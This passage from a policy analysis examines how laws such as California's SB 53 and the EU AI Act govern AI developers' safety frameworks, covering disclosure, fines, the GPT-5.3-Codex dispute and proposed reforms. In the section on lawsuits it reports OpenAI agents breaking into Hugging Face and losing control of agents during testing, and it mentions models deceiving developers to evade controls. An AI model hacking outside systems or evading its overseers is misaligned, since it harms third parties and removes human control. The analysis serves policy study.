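The risk of misuse is the strongest reason for secrecy. A transcript in which a model corrects a novice's mistakes in growing a virus could help someone else avoid them, and a list of untested weaknesses in a company's security could help a thief. But an attacker would learn little from a score except that the model is capable, which the company's marketing may already suggest.

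Redactions to protect trade secrets are harder to judge. A company that has paid for a discovery has a fair claim to keep it secret, and Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that details of how it speeds up research could help others do the same. That argument is plausible for training methods. It is weaker for a finding such as how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because competitors would learn that something works but not how to do it. The argument also suits the company, which is a reason to have an outsider review each redaction but not to dismiss the argument.

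Secrecy leaves more work for regulators, who have few staff. If a dozen developers filed capability records every three months, an authority would receive 48 filings a year, each covering several models and tests. California has no dedicated office to read them. Publishing the less sensitive parts would let academics, journalists and rival companies help check them at no cost to the state. For example, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, noticed at the time that OpenAI had narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models. Officials can also miss things that embarrass their own government, or face pressure not to pursue a powerful company, and public evidence makes such failures easier to see.

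Authorities can't count on companies to publish more voluntarily. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. The fall may be partly due to new indicators and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, so it is only indirect evidence about safety frameworks. But IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, which suggests that low scores result more from companies' choices than from any general need for secrecy.

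The best default is to publish results and reasons but keep dangerous content and methods confidential. Confidentiality for commercial secrets should expire. A developer could withhold a training detail for a year, then have to publish it or persuade the authority that competitors could still exploit it. Information that would help someone build a weapon or steal a model should have no such deadline.

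## Enforce the duties without rewarding vaguer promises

If an inspector finds that a developer released a model without the safeguards its framework required, California can seek a fine of up to $1 million. But the company wrote the rule it broke, and it can rewrite that rule. Fines could therefore lead companies to promise less:

1. The law penalises a developer for breaking its own framework.
2. A precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one, and a breach is easier to prove.
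3. Each precise commitment therefore adds legal risk, which the developer can reduce by blurring or deleting the commitment.
4. The law lets it do this if it publishes the new text with a justification.

In the earlier example, the developer would take on more legal risk by making a specific promise than a vague one. It would plainly break its rule if it promised strict safeguards at 40 points and then released a 52-point model without them. If it had promised safeguards only for models that give "a meaningful level of assistance", the Attorney General would first have to prove what those words meant.

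### What the penalties cover

Under the text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, a large developer can face a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document that complies with the act
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk or whether it follows its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

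The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer that published a material modification without a justification would probably fall under the first item, so California can already act on some unexplained changes.

The ban on false statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception does not cover the other three failures, so a developer that broke its framework through an honest mistake would still be liable, although a court could set a lower penalty.

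The ban might apply to a company that described a loosened threshold as "sharpened", because that description is a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The ban would be harder to apply to a company that left the change out of its announcement.

The maximum is very small for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, which works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

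The total penalty could be higher if a court found many violations, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear on what counts as one violation. Suppose a company failed to justify a revision as large as Anthropic's February rewrite, which weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments. If a court counted each commitment as a separate violation, the maximum would be $56 million, or about seven hours of Anthropic's revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

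The EU's fines are much larger. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, and the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A fast-growing company faces a lower limit at first because the limit is based on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion.

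The Commission has had this power since August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

These fines give companies less reason to weaken their frameworks, because a company can't change its duties under the AI Act by rewriting its framework. The fines are for breaches of the act. The Commission must take commitments under the code of practice into account when it sets a fine, so signing the code may also help a company.

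### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, The Midas Project made what may be the first public accusation under the law. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). The model was the first that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

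Nolan (2026) reports both sides' arguments in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project said the High rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

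OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The group also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

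If OpenAI was right that its rule was ambiguous, it settled the rule's meaning in a report on the model the rule was supposed to govern. The framework's text stayed the same, so an official comparing versions would have seen no change. It is unclear under SB 53 whether such a clarification is a material modification. Drafters should treat it as one and require the developer to publish it before releasing a model that relies on it.

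If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still argue under the good-faith exception that its statements about compliance were honest and reasonable, but that argument would not excuse a failure to apply the safeguards.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public case under SB 53 appears to have followed.

### Lawsuits under older laws

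California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The title of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and secure testing and broke its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

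According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that it was working on the problem and that every major AI laboratory faced it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's maximum, but courts have sometimes counted each person misled as a separate violation. SB 53 leaves such laws in force, so a vague framework offers limited protection to a company that makes specific assurances elsewhere.

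The investigation also shows that an authority may learn little if it waits for a dispute before asking for records. In August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about its failure to confirm that its test environment was isolated. California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

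*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state said it had received public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". If that is accurate, the subpoenas had produced less than a routine filing duty would have. An authority that already held the company's procedures and test records could have started by comparing them with what happened.

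Other plaintiffs have also used general laws. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's unfair competition law, and the groups asked for a court order, not damages.

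That suit shows another reason a company might disclose less. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. For example, it cites a statement in Anthropic's securities filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lawyer who read the complaint might advise a company to publish fewer such warnings, even accurate ones.

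None of these actions concerns a revision to a safety framework. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have taken public action over an unexplained framework change, so companies have no public example of a penalty for one. Confidential inquiries may exist.

### Have fines made frameworks vaguer?

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supports part of the argument, because unclear wording gave OpenAI a defence. But OpenAI wrote that framework in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, so fear of the law's fines can't explain the ambiguity. Before the law passed, xAI had also loosened its promise to notify law enforcement. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" across the industry, including in rules on pausing development.

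Zhu's figures don't show that frameworks began to weaken faster once SB 53 applied. In the three revisions before 2026 that came with a published account, 74% to 94% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. In four of the five such revisions since then, the share was below 74%. The exception was Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy, at 93%. The companies differ between the two periods, so this comparison can't show that the law helped either.

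Companies also have reasons to make firm promises. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A precise framework may also help a company win customers who need to know how it manages risk. Compared with these benefits, avoiding a $1 million fine is a weak reason to make a framework vaguer.

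However, this evidence comes from a period when nobody had publicly paid a fine for breaking a framework. After the first penalty, company lawyers would probably review every use of "will" and every number in their frameworks. Larger fines would make that review more thorough. If a legislature raised California's maximum fine to the European level without setting minimum content for frameworks, companies could respond by weakening their promises.

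### Remedies for the incentive

Four remedies each address a different part of the problem. The table applies them to the developer that raises its threshold from 40 to 60 on 1 October and releases a model scoring 52 the same day.

| Remedy | What it would do in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content | Stop the developer replacing its threshold with "a meaningful level of assistance" | The developer can still choose a lenient number |
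| Duty to list changes | Make the developer report the move from 40 to 60 as a weakening | The weakening still takes effect |
| Advance notice | Keep the threshold at 40 until the end of October | It delays justified corrections too |
| Legal floor | Make a threshold of 60 unlawful if the state requires strict safeguards from 45 | The state has to choose a sound level and keep it current |

A minimum-content rule would require every framework to state the test, the result that triggers action, the action and the person responsible. This would prevent the easiest way of weakening a framework, which is to make it vaguer, but a numerical limit could still be far too lenient, as xAI's former limit on dishonesty was.

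A duty to list changes is easier to enforce because an authority can prove that a developer left one out by comparing two texts. The authority doesn't have to establish what "appropriate" means or how dangerous a model is. The duty applies equally to strong and weak promises, so a developer can't reduce its exposure by promising less. But a developer whose framework is already weak will have few changes left to list.

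Developers should have to give advance notice only when they weaken a rule. Thirty days' notice would give an authority time to ask for the control group's score before the new threshold took effect. The developer would not need permission for the change, and it could still release its model on 1 October if it applied the strict safeguards. The authority should be able to waive the notice period when the old rule is causing harm, for example by delaying a security fix.

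A minimum legal standard is the most effective option because it limits how much a company can gain by weakening its promises. SB 53 sets no such standard. ARI points out that the act does not require a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk it has found in a deployed system. The company has that duty only if it promised in its framework to reduce the risk.

The minimum requirements should be the same for every developer. Forbidding each company to fall below its own earlier promises, as the nuclear rules on reduced commitments partly do, would put the tightest limits on the companies that had promised most. It would also give new developers a strong reason to start with weak frameworks. With a common minimum, a company that promises more can later withdraw the extra commitment, provided it lists and explains the change.

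A floor also needs a measurement that is comparable across companies, and most risks don't have one yet. A legislature could start with duties that don't depend on capability scores, such as testing before large-scale internal use, and add thresholds as common tests become available.

Since SB 53 ties the size of a penalty to severity, the Attorney General could publish a policy on how the office will judge severity, probably without new legislation. The office could seek the highest penalties for making false statements or secretly weakening a framework, and much lower ones when a company missed a promise stricter than the law required, reported this promptly and corrected it. Companies could then make ambitious promises with less risk, and would have a stronger reason not to conceal failures.

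Legislators could also tell courts to read ambiguous wording against the developer that wrote it, as courts often do with insurance contracts. Under this rule, OpenAI would have gained nothing from the ambiguity it described. The rule would not help with promises that are clearly optional, such as "we may pause."

### What the 2026 proposals would reveal

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to models that are still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development.

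This would fill a gap. Constantin relays Politico's report that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Most of SB 53's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. A serious break-in can fall outside all of these definitions. OpenAI's proposal would reveal more about dangerous behaviour but, as reported, would not make framework changes easier to follow.

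Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, focuses on outside evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

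Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer objected that the draft set no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. If he is right, authorities would receive more reports but could rely on them less.

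The other main criticism concerns the power to block a model. Only Commerce could suspend one, and it would first have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That high bar would matter to an authority tracking capabilities, because a record of capabilities over time is most useful before a danger becomes imminent.

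In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that these principles should come before a dedicated British bill.

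| Proposal | What it would add to visibility | What it would leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's request to California | Monitoring of models in training and evaluation for serious security incidents | How and why frameworks change |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Checks by registered evaluators and reports of imminent risks | How reliable the evaluators are, and what would replace state disclosure rules |
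| Manchester Compact | Disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, in countries that agree | The detailed duties, and who would enforce them |

The compact could make comparisons easier if it led countries to ask for the same records. For it to do more than the Seoul pledges did, governments would have to turn its principles into specific duties.

California may also go beyond disclosure. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* reports on a new bill that would slow AI development through "speed limits" and better manage its risks. A speed limit would require a reliable measure of progress, so the state would have more reason to require comparable capability records.

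### Whether federal law should displace state duties

Anthropic's draft would displace some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. After criticism, Anthropic said the draft's wording on displacement was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

There is a good case for one national system. Developers offer the same models across the country, but deadlines for reporting incidents differ between states. A federal agency can handle classified evidence and could probably hire specialists more easily than several small state offices could. Using one set of forms would also make records easier to compare.

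The case against displacing state laws is that Congress could remove existing duties without replacing them. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework, because it lacks verification, standards for commitments and the flexibility to change with the technology. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, New York and Illinois couldn't fill those gaps, and Illinois might lose its independent audits before the first one took place.

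SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could apply if a contract required a developer to keep test results secret. California should ask developers to disclose when they rely on this exception, even if they can't disclose the contract's terms.

A federal law that set a minimum and let states require more would preserve the most information, but companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. As a reasonable compromise, federal law could displace a state duty only after an equivalent federal duty had taken effect, and only if state officials and the public still received at least as much information. Under that test, a federal evaluator's confidential report could not replace California's public framework and justification.

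New York's law has not yet taken effect, so if Congress displaced state disclosure laws early in 2027, the state's new office could lose its rule-making power before using it.
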